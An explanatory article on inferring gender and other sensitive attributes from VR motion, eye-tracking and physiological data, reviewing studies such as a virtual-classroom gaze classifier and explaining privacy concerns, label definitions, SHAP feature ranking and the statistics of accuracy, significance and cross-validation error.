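# Inferring gender and other sensitive attributes from behavioural and biometric data: accuracy, fairness and privacy

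## What is being inferred, and from what?

In one study, sixth-graders wore virtual-reality headsets that recorded where they looked while they watched a lesson in a simulated classroom. A computer model then used the recordings to guess whether each pupil was a girl or a boy, and did clearly better than a coin toss.

Attribute inference means predicting a person's traits from data collected for another purpose. Headsets track their wearers to draw the scene from the right angle, smartwatches measure the pulse for fitness statistics, and keyboards register keystrokes to put text on a screen. Machine-learning models can predict traits such as sex, age and ethnicity from this data, though few people think of it as information about those traits. Accuracy varies a good deal by signal and trait.

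A protected characteristic is a trait on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. British law lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. A sensitive attribute is any trait whose disclosure can harm the person. Sensitive attributes include the protected characteristics, as well as health and political opinion. Low income is not on the British list, but it can be sensitive because many people prefer to keep it private.

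### Attribute inference and identification

Suppose a school keeps a headset recording but deletes the pupil's name from it. Working out that the recording came from Anna is identification, while working out only that it came from a girl is attribute inference.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in its guidance *Biometric recognition* that identification answers the question "Who is this person?" by comparing a new sample with stored ones, so it can only succeed if the database already holds a sample from that person. Attribute inference needs no such sample, so anyone with a model trained on other people's recordings can apply it to a stranger. The ICO (2024) therefore left systems that "make inferences about people based on observable characteristics" to separate guidance.

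Recognising people and predicting their gender are technically similar tasks. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of motion data from headsets. They point out that a researcher can often turn a model that recognises people into one that predicts gender by keeping the same recordings and learning algorithm and replacing the participants' ID numbers with their genders.

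Hiding who people are therefore does not by itself hide what they are like. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, treats the two separately. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, contain three tests for anonymous data: whether anyone can isolate one individual's record, link the data to other data about the same person, or infer something about the person from the data. The board also uses "identifiable" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. A person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, with or without a name.

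### How a model learns to guess

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here usually "female" and "male". It learns from labelled data, which are recordings whose class the researcher already knows. The researcher often first reduces each recording to features, which are numbers such as the average time the gaze rests on one spot or how often the head turns. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In testing, the researcher runs the model on recordings not used in training and counts the correct answers.

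Some models don't use hand-designed features. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,000 players of Beat Saber, a game about slicing flying blocks with two virtual sabres. Their model's input was the position and orientation of the player's head and two hands, 21 numbers per frame, over 1,024 frames.

Nair and colleagues used up to 100 recordings per player. If they had split the recordings at random, nearly every player would have appeared in both the training set and the test set. The model could then have scored well by recognising a player's personal style and recalling the label that went with it, without learning anything about how men and women in general move. Its accuracy would have been a very poor guide to how well it works on people it hasn't seen. They instead used a person-disjoint split, in which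 no player appears in both sets. For each trait, they set aside 20 players from each class for tuning and testing and trained on the rest.

### What the label records

A model learns about sex or gender only from its labels, so it matters what they stand for. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the binary*, use "sex" for bodily attributes such as chromosomes and genitals, "gender" for a social category and a person's own sense of who they are, and "perceived gender" for what somebody else takes a person to be. The distinction has practical consequences for voice data. Testosterone at puberty tends to lengthen and thicken the vocal cords, which lowers the voice. Most cisgender men (men whose sex at birth was recorded as male), many trans men and some trans women have gone through this change. A model that relies on pitch is responding to this physical change, whether the dataset calls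 its labels "sex" or "gender".

Researchers are often vague about what they mean by gender. Sanchez and colleagues read 107 papers on speech and sex or gender published from 2013 to 2023 at Interspeech, a large speech-technology conference. Of these, 73.8% did not define gender and 80.4% did not separate it from sex. The sample covers only one conference in one field, and definitions became somewhat more common in its last few years.

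In practice a label usually comes from one of a few places:

- A box that the person ticked. Nair and colleagues asked "What is your sex?", and the virtual-classroom study also relied on what pupils reported. The boxes on offer limit the answers: Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, let contributors choose only "female" or "male" in its 2021 release and added "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say" by early 2024.
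- An administrative or clinical record, which generally carries over whatever somebody entered when the file was opened.
- An annotator's guess from a photograph, a video or a voice.
- A guess by software. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes automatic labels of perceived gender for people in a very large collection of web images, with the warning that visual cues do not settle a person's sex or self-identified gender. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) relies on two lexicons of first names, and its labels are explicitly "name-based classifications".

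A model's accuracy is how often its predictions match these labels. If annotators supplied the labels, 90% accuracy means that the predictions match the annotators' judgements nine times in ten, including any mistakes. If software supplied them, high accuracy may only mean that the model has learned to reproduce the software's output.

Sanchez and colleagues go further and say that the only way to know somebody's gender is to ask. That seems right for any particular person, since their answer would take precedence over anything in a recording. A model can still match people's own answers more often than chance, which is all that most studies in this field are designed to show.

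### The signals and the devices that record them

The raw material ranges from things people do on purpose to things their bodies do without them.

| Kind of signal | Examples | Everyday devices |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate behaviour | typing, handwriting | keyboards, phones, tablets with a stylus |
| Largely involuntary behaviour | gaze, gait, the way the head and hands move | headsets, cameras, phones and watches with motion sensors |
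| Physiology | pulse, electrical activity of the heart, brain waves | smartwatches and fitness bands, EEG headbands |

Most watches measure the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back as blood volume changes. Electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp.

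The data are sorted by how much control a person has over them, though the categories overlap. A typist chooses the words but has little control over the rhythm of the keystrokes. An eye tracker records gaze, but also pupil width, which is physiological. Control matters because it determines whether people can protect themselves by acting differently. Nair and colleagues describe motion patterns as largely subconscious and ingrained in muscle memory, and so hard to disguise. Physiological signals are even harder to disguise. The ICO's *Biometrics* (2022) notes that people can replace a leaked password but not a fingerprint, their DNA or a subconscious emotional response.

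A single headset can record the head, eyes, hands and facial expressions, and with extra equipment the whole body, according to a review by Ibragimov and colleagues. It samples the head and hands 60 to 144 times a second. In a multiplayer game, the application sends these data to a server, which forwards them to other players' devices so that they can draw the player's avatar. A player who changes the avatar's appearance still moves in the same way. One dataset in the review contains recordings from as many as 105,000 users, taken from files that players had uploaded publicly.

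### The point-light walkers

The discovery that movement can reveal a person's sex is much older than headsets. In the 1970s, psychologists at Wesleyan University in Connecticut adopted Gunnar Johansson's technique of showing moving people as only a few bright dots. As *A Biomechanical Invariant for Gait Perception* (Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski, 1978) explains, they wrapped reflective bicycle tape around walkers' joints, pointed bright lights at the walkers and recorded them with a television camera. With the monitor's contrast at maximum and its brightness near minimum, clothes and hair vanished and only patches of light remained.

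Kozlowski and Cutting (1977), in *Recognizing the sex of a walker from a dynamic point-light display*, asked observers to say whether each walker was a man or a woman. Troje (2002) calls this the first study of gender recognition from biological motion. The 20 observers watched films of six walkers seen from the side, received no feedback, and were right 63% of the time. Lights on the ankles alone still allowed some recognition, while unusual arm swing or walking speed generally interfered with it. When the observers saw still frames instead of films, they scored 46%, no better than guessing.

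Kozlowski and Cutting concluded that the information lay in the motion, but later work makes this less certain. Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld (2023), in *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification*, observe that only one of the 20 original observers had guessed that the stills showed people, so their failure to tell the sex is unsurprising. Bobbert and colleagues joined the dots into stick figures and showed walkers from the front. Their observers scored 73% on films. On stills, they scored 68% if they had not yet seen the films and 74% if they had. From the front, then, observers seem to rely mostly on body shape. The older result may still hold for side views, which hide the width of the shoulders and hips. The same caution applies to headsets, because a recording of "movement" also contains the height of the wearer's head above the floor.

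The averages also conceal large differences between walkers. Cutting and colleagues reanalysed data on 14 walkers from a related experiment with 102 observers. The observers called each of the seven women male between 20% and 47% of the time, and each of the seven men between 52% and 76%, so they judged some walkers well but were close to chance on others. One woman, who never swung her arms, was called male about 46% of the time. The researchers dropped her from further statistical analysis, partly because they doubted that she belonged to the same population as the other female walkers. Her exclusion is an early example of a difficulty with any model of "typical" men and women.

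The same laboratory had also tested whether people could be identified this way. In *Recognizing friends by their walk* (1977), Cutting and Kozlowski reported that viewers could recognise themselves and others from the same sort of display.

### Three reasons for making the guess

Kozlowski and Cutting wanted to understand perception. Their result concerned men and women as groups, and wrong answers did not harm individual walkers. Much current work has a similar aim. The virtual-classroom researchers, for example, wanted to learn how girls and boys differ in what they attend to during a lesson. Such studies can tolerate many individual errors as long as the errors are not skewed in one direction. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* labels researchers individually, but then counts men, women and unknowns for each project and institution. These counts could be skewed if the lexicon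 fails more often on some kinds of name than on others, because such errors would not cancel out.

Labelling individuals in order to act on the label is a different task. If a tutoring program inferred pupils' gender from their eye movements and gave girls and boys different help, every wrong guess would give a pupil the wrong version. Sanchez and colleagues object even to the usual name for such systems, "automatic gender recognition", arguing that the software assigns a gender rather than recognising one.

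Nair and colleagues had yet another purpose, to demonstrate a privacy risk. They wanted to show that an ordinary game exposes many traits at once, and they say they were not looking for the best way to infer any particular one. Of the 50 traits they tried to infer, 41 came out above chance at the conventional threshold of statistical significance. Modest accuracy is enough for this purpose. A score of 63% can establish that recordings reveal something about a player's sex, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how to treat any one player.

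Such demonstrations remain fairly rare. Of the 62 papers on attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues examined, 49 dealt with recognising people and only eight with demographic traits. A company that wanted the labels could also use a model that a researcher had trained only to expose a leak. Nair and colleagues warn that using such models on people who have not knowingly agreed to it would raise significant ethical concerns.

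## How does a model guess gender from eye movements?

People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they take in a scene by moving their eyes, usually three or four times a second (Hessels, 2020, *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?*). Each fast jump is called a saccade, and each pause between jumps is called a fixation. A few minutes of recorded gaze therefore contain hundreds of small choices about where to look and for how long.

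In the virtual-classroom study, the researchers trained models to guess from such recordings whether a participant was a girl or a boy. Most work on gender and gaze follows roughly the same steps.

### Recording the lesson

The researchers recorded 381 sixth-graders, 179 girls and 202 boys, with an average age of 11.5. Each pupil wore a headset whose built-in eye tracker measured gaze 120 times a second. The lesson, "Understanding how computers think", lasted about 15 minutes. A virtual teacher explained ideas such as loops and sequences, asked questions and set two exercises, while a screen on the front wall showed the content. Virtual classmates occasionally raised their hands and turned around.

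Conditions differed between pupils. Some sat in the front row and others at the back, some saw cartoon figures and others realistic ones, and the share of classmates who raised their hands ranged from 20% to 80%. The researchers had varied these conditions for a different purpose, and they pooled all the recordings to predict gender.

The researchers then excluded 39 girls and 62 boys who had not completed the lesson or whose eye tracker had captured less than 90% of the signal. That left 140 girls and 140 boys, so random guessing would be right half the time. They also cut the teacher's closing summary, which left about 13 minutes of data per pupil.

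### Splitting gaze into fixations and saccades

The raw data are the direction of the gaze, the position of the head and the width of the pupils. Software uses the speed of the gaze to distinguish fixations, when the eyes rest on a point, from saccades, when they jump to another. If the gaze turns by a tenth of a degree between two samples taken 1/120 of a second apart, it is moving at 12 degrees per second, which is slow enough to count as a fixation. During a saccade it moves many times faster.

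Headsets add a complication, because wearers can turn their heads while keeping their eyes on the same object. The researchers therefore first separated periods when the head was nearly still (turning at less than 7 degrees per second) from periods when it was moving. They then applied two rules:

- A fixation is a stretch of 100 to 500 milliseconds in which the head is still and the gaze moves at less than 30 degrees per second.
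- A saccade is a stretch of 30 to 80 milliseconds in which the gaze moves at more than 60 degrees per second.

Some of the recording fits neither rule. Under a literal reading of the 500-millisecond limit, a steady one-second look at the teacher does not count as a fixation.

The thresholds are conventions, and the researchers adapted theirs from earlier work because no standard existed for lessons in virtual reality. Haria, Al Zaidawi and Maneth (2022), in *Predicting Gender via Eye Movements*, used a single cut-off of 20 degrees per second and treated everything that was not a fixation as a saccade. Mercer Moss, Baddeley and Canagarajah (2012), in *Eye Movements to Natural Images as a Function of Sex and Personality*, counted a fixation whenever the gaze stayed within half a degree for at least 80 milliseconds, without using speed. "Fixation duration" therefore means slightly different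 things in different studies, which is one reason to compare them carefully.

### From one minute of gaze to 43 numbers

The researchers cut each recording into windows and computed 43 features for each window. They tried ten window lengths, from 10 to 100 seconds, and chose 60 seconds as the best compromise across their models. This gave 13 windows per pupil, or about 3,640 in total.

| What the features describe | Number | Examples |
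|---|---|---|
| Head movement | 1 | how often the head moves |
| Fixations in general | 6 | fixations per second, average duration |
| Attention to the teacher, screen and classmates | 19 | time spent on each, longest fixation on each, number of different classmates looked at |
| Saccades | 15 | saccades per second, size, peak speed |
| Pupils | 2 | average width, variation in width |

Nearly half the features depend on what was in the room, so a model trained on them learns about attention in this lesson as well as how eyes move in general.

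The researchers divided each pupil measurement by a baseline taken over about one second, so the model received relative changes in pupil width. This step would have hidden most of any difference between girls and boys in absolute pupil size.

### Training the classifiers

The researchers compared five learning algorithms. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A support vector machine separates the two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. In this study, the boundary could be curved.

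The other three algorithms combine many decision trees, each of which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as "Did the head move more often than a set threshold?" A random forest builds its trees separately and pools their answers. XGBoost and LightGBM build them one after another, so that each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. The LightGBM model here had 600 trees.

For each run, the researchers set aside a fifth of the pupils for testing. They used a fifth of the remaining pupils to choose the models' settings and trained on the rest. All 13 windows from a pupil stayed in the same group, so the split was person-disjoint. After choosing the settings, they retrained each model on all the pupils outside the test group. Over five runs, every pupil was in the test group once. The researchers did this ten times, with new random groups each time, for 50 runs in total.

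With all 43 features, LightGBM was right 65.5% of the time and logistic regression 62.7%. The gap is small given how much more complicated LightGBM is, so logistic regression's simple weighted sum of the features apparently captured most of what the models could extract.

The model made a separate guess for every one-minute window, so these scores are shares of windows, not of children. Each test group contained 56 pupils, which gave about 730 windows. The model could label the same girl "female" in one minute and "male" in the next.

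Taking the majority of a pupil's 13 guesses might do better, but the gain depends on whether the model keeps making errors on the same pupils. At the study's best score, 70.8% of windows correct, the majority would be right for about 95% of pupils if errors in different minutes were unrelated. It would barely help if the model was wrong about the same pupils minute after minute. Persistent errors seem more likely, since a child who sits still in one minute will often sit still in the next. The researchers reported no score per child, so the true figure is unknown.

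### Shapley values and the choice of 24 features

A model with 600 trees is hard to interpret, so the researchers used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to find out which features it relied on. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game fairly among players who cooperate. It treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

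The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of $N$ features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $j$, and $f(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The square brackets contain the change in this average when $j$ is also known. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order.

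An invented example with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a window comes from a boy, using only head-movement rate and time spent on the teacher. For one particular window, its estimates are:

| Known features | Estimated probability of "boy" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Head movement only | 0.62 |
| Time on teacher only | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.74 |

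Learning the head-movement rate before the time on the teacher raises the estimate by 0.12 (from 0.50 to 0.62), and learning it afterwards raises the estimate by 0.18 (from 0.56 to 0.74). The two orders are equally likely, so the Shapley value of head movement is the average, 0.15. For time on the teacher, the increases are 0.06 and 0.12, and the average is 0.09. The two values add up to 0.24, the full increase from 0.50 to 0.74. The main attraction of the method is that Shapley values always add up to the difference between the starting estimate and the final prediction.

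With 43 features, the formula requires more than four trillion comparisons for each feature. The researchers used TreeExplainer, a version of the method that uses the structure of decision trees to avoid most of these comparisons. They then ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley value over many windows.

They also used the ranking to simplify the models. They removed features one at a time, starting with the least important, and retrained after each removal until a single feature remained. For each algorithm, they reported the feature set with the best score.

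| Classifier | Accuracy with all 43 features | Accuracy with the best set | Features in that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 65.5% | 70.8% | 24 |
| XGBoost | 63.5% | 67.9% | 26 |
| Random forest | 63.1% | 67.2% | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 62.7% | 67.1% | 21 |
| Support vector machine | 63.8% | 66.7% | 26 |

Removing features can improve a model trained on only a few hundred pupils. In a group that small, some features will differ between girls and boys only by chance, and a model that relies on them does worse on new pupils. But picking the best of 43 scores can make a model look better than it is, unless the choice and the final test use different pupils.

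### Which features mattered

Head-movement rate had the most influence on the model's prediction, and frequent movement made "boy" more likely. Next were the average length of fixations on the teacher and then the longest fixation on the screen, and high values of both made "girl" more likely. The number of different classmates a child looked at and the total time spent looking at them also ranked near the top, and high values of these made "boy" more likely. Saccades and pupil diameter contributed less.

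The study's most informative feature described the head, although the researchers call all 43 features "eye movement features" for convenience. They did not report how well the model performs without head data, so a tracker that records only the eyes might well do worse.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided behaviour into features. Several of the 43 features measure attention to the teacher, using the number of fixations, their average length or the total time. When features overlap like this, their importance tends to be split between them, whereas head movement had only one feature, which received all of its importance. Attention to the teacher as a whole may therefore matter more than its place in the ranking suggests.

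### Other studies of gender and gaze

Mercer Moss and colleagues used a different method. They showed 26 women and 26 men 80 images, including stills from romance, action and wildlife films and works of art. Each participant saw every image three times, for five seconds each time, and rated a different quality at each viewing. For every image, the researchers made one map of where women had looked and one of where men had looked. They left out one participant at a time and calculated which map fitted that person's fixations better.

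The score averaged 59% over all the images, or 60% when longer fixations counted for more. It was 64% for romance and action stills and 55% for wildlife and surrealist images. Men and women evidently differed more in how they looked at pictures of people than at pictures of animals. For single images, the score ranged from 40% to 79%.

Mercer Moss and colleagues calculated these percentages by averaging the probability that the model assigned to each person's true sex, so the percentages are not shares of correct guesses. If a model assigns 0.9 to one viewer's true sex and 0.4 to another's, the average is 65%, although only one of the two guesses is right.

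Abdi Sargezeh, Tavakoli and Daliri (2019), in *Gender-based eye movement differences in passive indoor picture viewing*, guessed gender with about 70% accuracy for 25 men and 20 women who simply looked at pictures of interiors. They used general measures such as the length of the gaze path and the size of the saccades. Haria and colleagues later tried six measures from that study on 45 people looking at faces and got 55% accuracy.

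Al-Zaidawi (2022), in *Machine learning classification of user attributes via eye movements*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bremen, argues that gender can be predicted from eye movements at ages 9 and 10, although earlier research suggested that differences between the sexes appeared only in adults. In an experiment published with colleagues in 2020, children of that age read text while a tracker followed their eyes. The accuracy was 63.8% for children without dyslexia and 60.7% for children with it. The thesis also reports that recording length affects accuracy and that prediction works better when participants are tired.

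The highest accuracy has come from tracking people's eyes as they look at faces. Coutrot, Binetti and colleagues (2016), in *Face exploration dynamics differentiate men and women*, recorded 405 people of 58 nationalities watching videos of an actor's face. Women looked over more of the face, and women watching actresses looked more at the eye on the left side. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that the team could tell a viewer's gender with nearly 80% accuracy. Haria and colleagues got 65.2% from 370 of the same participants using other features and algorithms. The choice of method can evidently change accuracy by more than ten percentage points, even when the viewers and the faces are the same.

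| Study | People | What they looked at | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer Moss and colleagues | 52 adults | film stills and art | 60% on average, 64% for romance and action stills |
| Coutrot and colleagues | 405 | videos of faces | nearly 80% |
| Abdi Sargezeh and colleagues | 45 adults | pictures of interiors | about 70% |
| Al Zaidawi and colleagues (2020) | children aged 9–10 | text | 63.8% without dyslexia, 60.7% with it |
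| Haria and colleagues | 370 adults | faces | 65.2% |
| Virtual-classroom study | 280 children | a lesson in virtual reality | 70.8% |

The studies also differ in how much data each guess uses. The virtual classroom study used one minute of gaze, Haria and colleagues used two minutes, and Mercer Moss and colleagues used three short viewings of a single picture. A lower score from 15 seconds of data does not necessarily mean the signal was weaker.

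A larger sample has not changed the accuracy much. *Classifying Sex Based On Eye Tracking Data*, a student project at Utrecht University, used recordings of 1,242 visitors to the NEMO museum and reached 70%, the target the students had taken from earlier work.

Research on predicting traits from gaze has grown enough to support a systematic review, *Eye-Based Recognition of User Traits and States* (Langner, Toreini and Maedche, 2025), but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported better accuracy for gender. The best current estimate is still about 65% to 70%, and the result of nearly 80% for faces is an outlier.

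Recent studies mostly find small average differences between women's and men's eye movements. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) includes data on where museum visitors looked. When text appeared in a scene, women spent 22.1% of their gaze time on it and men 22.2%. The difference between age groups was far larger, with children aged 3 to 6 spending 6.4% of their gaze time on text and adults aged 19 to 34 spending 21.6%.

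*A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction* (2025) describes tests on 20 versions of news pages. Age had a statistically significant effect on where people looked in five versions, and gender did in one. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 tests would produce one significant result on average even if gender had no effect.

### Why a reliable difference can still give poor guesses

A group difference can be real and still be of little use for judging individuals. *Visual Attention to Emotional Faces in Children* (2026) reports that girls and boys distributed their fixations differently over parts of the face. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but it accounted for only about 1.7% of the variation in the number of fixations, after allowing for the other effects in the analysis.

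The clearest evidence comes from *Age- and Sex-Based Developmental Biomarkers in Eye Movements* (Carrick, Hunfalvay and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a much larger sample of 11,871 males and 11,686 females aged 6 to 80. Most had visited optometrists in the United States. Participants followed a moving dot, looked back and forth between two dots and tried to keep their eyes still on a target.

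The researchers expressed each difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A $d$ of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

| Measure | Male average | Female average | Size of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of horizontal saccades (degrees per second) | 54.2 | 47.8 | 0.41 |
| Saccades while following a dot vertically | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.36 |
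| Speed of vertical saccades (degrees per second) | 53.3 | 48.9 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy of horizontal saccades (distance from target) | 12.2 | 11.1 | 0.19 |
| Steadiness of fixation (spread of gaze) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 |
| Size of horizontal saccades (millimetres) | 197.4 | 197.3 | 0.00 |

The abstract states that the sexes differed significantly on all eye movement functions, but in the paper's own comparison they did not differ significantly on four of the 13 measures. The female participants were also more than two years older on average. Saccades slow after about age 20, so age may explain a little of the gap in speed.

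Saccade speed is the strongest of these measures, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size in a sample this large. But it is still a poor way to tell individuals apart. The averages differ by only 6.4 degrees per second, while the standard deviations are 17.1 for males and 13.6 for females, so the two groups overlap heavily. Suppose a classifier labels everyone above 51 degrees per second, halfway between the averages, as male. If speeds follow a bell curve, it will be right for about 57% of males and 59% of females.

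A larger sample estimates the two averages more precisely, so even a tiny difference eventually becomes statistically significant, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between the groups. Mercer Moss and colleagues found that fixations lasted 305 milliseconds on average for men and 320 for women, with a standard deviation of at least 230. That is a $d$ of about 0.06, enough to classify roughly 51% of single fixations correctly. The difference was highly significant because the test treated about 180,000 fixations from only 52 people as independent observations, which overstates how certain the difference is.

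For two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions and the same spread, the best possible accuracy from one measure is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/2)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. A $d$ of 0.41 gives 58%.

Classifiers do better than this by combining measures. If the measures are unrelated to one another within each sex, their combined difference is

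$$D = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$$

Applying this to all 13 measures in Carrick and colleagues' comparison gives a $D$ of about 0.75 and an accuracy of about 65%. The real accuracy would probably be lower because some of the measures overlap. For instance, people with fast horizontal saccades are likely to have fast vertical ones too. Carrick and colleagues conclude that eye movements can now be used to place individuals in age and sex groups "with remarkable accuracy", but they did not test a classifier, and their averages give little reason to expect one to be that accurate.

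By the same formula, the virtual-classroom accuracy of 70.8% corresponds to a combined difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly three times the difference in saccade speed. Classifying 95% of cases correctly would require a combined difference of about 3.3 standard deviations.

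## How far above chance is 65 or 70 per cent?

In a group with equal numbers of women and men, a coin toss labels about 50 people in every 100 correctly. A perfect model would label 50 more correctly. A model with 70% accuracy labels 20 more correctly, which is two-fifths of that possible improvement, and a model with 65% accuracy labels 15 more correctly, which is three-tenths.

A score of 65% could easily be luck in a study of 20 people, but almost certainly isn't in a study of 370. The score may also be too high because of how the researchers chose their model. In a group with few women, 65% may be no better than guessing "man" for everyone.

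### Accuracy and related measures

Suppose a model labels 40 women and 60 men, with these results:

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Men | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If "woman" is the class of interest, the 30 correctly labelled women are true positives (TP) and the 10 missed women are false negatives (FN). The 20 mislabelled men are false positives (FP) and the other 40 men are true negatives (TN). Most of the usual measures come from these four numbers.

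| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$ | 70% |
| Recall for women | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | 75% |
| Recall for men | $\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$ | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the two recalls | 71% |
| Precision for women | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | 60% |
| F1 for women | $\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$ | 67% |

Recall is the share of women whom the model labels correctly, which here is three-quarters. Precision is the share of its "woman" labels that are correct, which here is three in five. F1 combines recall and precision into one number that is low if either is low.

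Most models output a score, such as an estimated probability, and the researcher picks a cut-off above which the label is "woman". A lower cut-off finds more women and mislabels more men. AUC, the area under a curve that plots this trade-off, does not depend on the cut-off:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{woman}} > s_{\text{man}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{woman}} = s_{\text{man}})$$

Here $s$ is the score of a randomly chosen woman or man. If two women score 0.9 and 0.6, and three men score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a woman with a man. The woman has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

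AUC is usually a higher number than accuracy for the same classifier. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the previous section, the virtual-classroom accuracy of 70.8% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78, so a study that reports an AUC of 0.78 has not outperformed one that reports 71% accuracy.

Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In the table above, a program that always answered "man" would be right 60% of the time without using any data, so the model's 70% is only ten points better. More than 80% of the people who answered the survey by Nair and colleagues were male, so always answering "male" would have scored above 80% on the full sample. Both that study and the virtual-classroom study avoided this problem by testing equal numbers from each class, so the right baseline for both is 50%.

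### Ruling out luck

Even a model that has learned nothing will sometimes score well. The binomial test gives the probability of getting at least $k$ answers right out of $n$ by tossing a coin:

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05. With 20 people, 14 right answers give a $p$ of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021, so the model must get at least 15 right, or 75 per cent. The required percentage falls quickly as the number of people rises.

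| People tested | Right answers needed for p below 0.05 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 370 | 202 | 54.6% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% |

Guessing by coin flip would be at least 65% accurate on 20 people about 13% of the time. On 370 people, it would be that accurate less than once in 100 million attempts.

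Stricter significance thresholds require higher scores. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain waves, reports that with 200 trials a model must exceed 56% accuracy for a $p$ below 0.05, and 61% for a $p$ below 0.001. Passing a threshold shows only that the score is unlikely to be luck. With 10,000 people, even a useless model that is right 51% of the time would pass the 0.05 threshold.

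The binomial test assumes that the answers are independent, like separate coin tosses. A permutation test requires fewer assumptions. The researcher shuffles the labels, so that any connection between the recordings and gender is accidental, and then repeats the entire analysis. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, another brain-wave study, used this method for its hardest task, shuffling each participant's labels.

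After many shuffles, the researcher counts how often the shuffled data scored at least as well as the real data. With $B$ shuffles and $b$ such scores,

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If 4 of 999 shuffles reach the real score, $p$ is 0.005. For the virtual classroom, the right test would shuffle the labels among the 280 children while keeping each child's 13 one-minute windows together. Each shuffle should repeat every step that used the labels, including feature selection. The drawback is computing time, since 999 shuffles mean training everything 999 more times.

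### Worked case: 370 people and 50 random splits

Haria and colleagues aimed to produce what they called the first "stable" results on predicting gender from gaze. They had recordings of 185 women and 185 men. In each of 50 runs, they trained a model on a random 80% of these people and tested it on the other 74. The average accuracy was 65.2%, with a standard error of 0.80 percentage points.

A standard error of 0.80 seems to say that the true accuracy lies between about 63.6% and 66.8%. But the researchers calculated it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of runs:

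$$\text{SEM} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\text{runs}}}$$

Doing more runs reduces the standard error. With 200 runs, it fell to 0.31 points, with an accuracy of 63.9%. With 20,000, it would be about 0.03 points, although the study would still contain the same 370 people. The standard error therefore shows how precisely the researchers know the average accuracy over random splits of this group. It gives little information about how accurate the model would be for another group.

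A simple estimate of that second kind of uncertainty treats each person as one right or wrong answer:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.652 \times 0.348}{370}} \approx 0.025$$

The 95% margin is about twice this, or plus or minus 5 points, which puts the accuracy somewhere between 60% and 70%.

Another approach gives a similar result. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, use a correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2003 for repeated splits of the same data:

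$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\text{runs}} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

More runs shrink the first term under the root but not the second, which here is 74/296, or 0.25. Haria and colleagues' standard error implies that single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which gives a corrected margin of plus or minus 6 points. Their separate estimate of 4.1 points for a single run gives a margin of plus or minus 4.

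Even these margins may be too narrow. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared estimated accuracy with accuracy on fresh data in brain imaging. With 100 samples, the binomial formula gives a margin of about 7 points in either direction, but the observed errors were around 10 points. Across 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that the usual "95%" intervals calculated from the spread between test groups contained the right value only 55% of the time.

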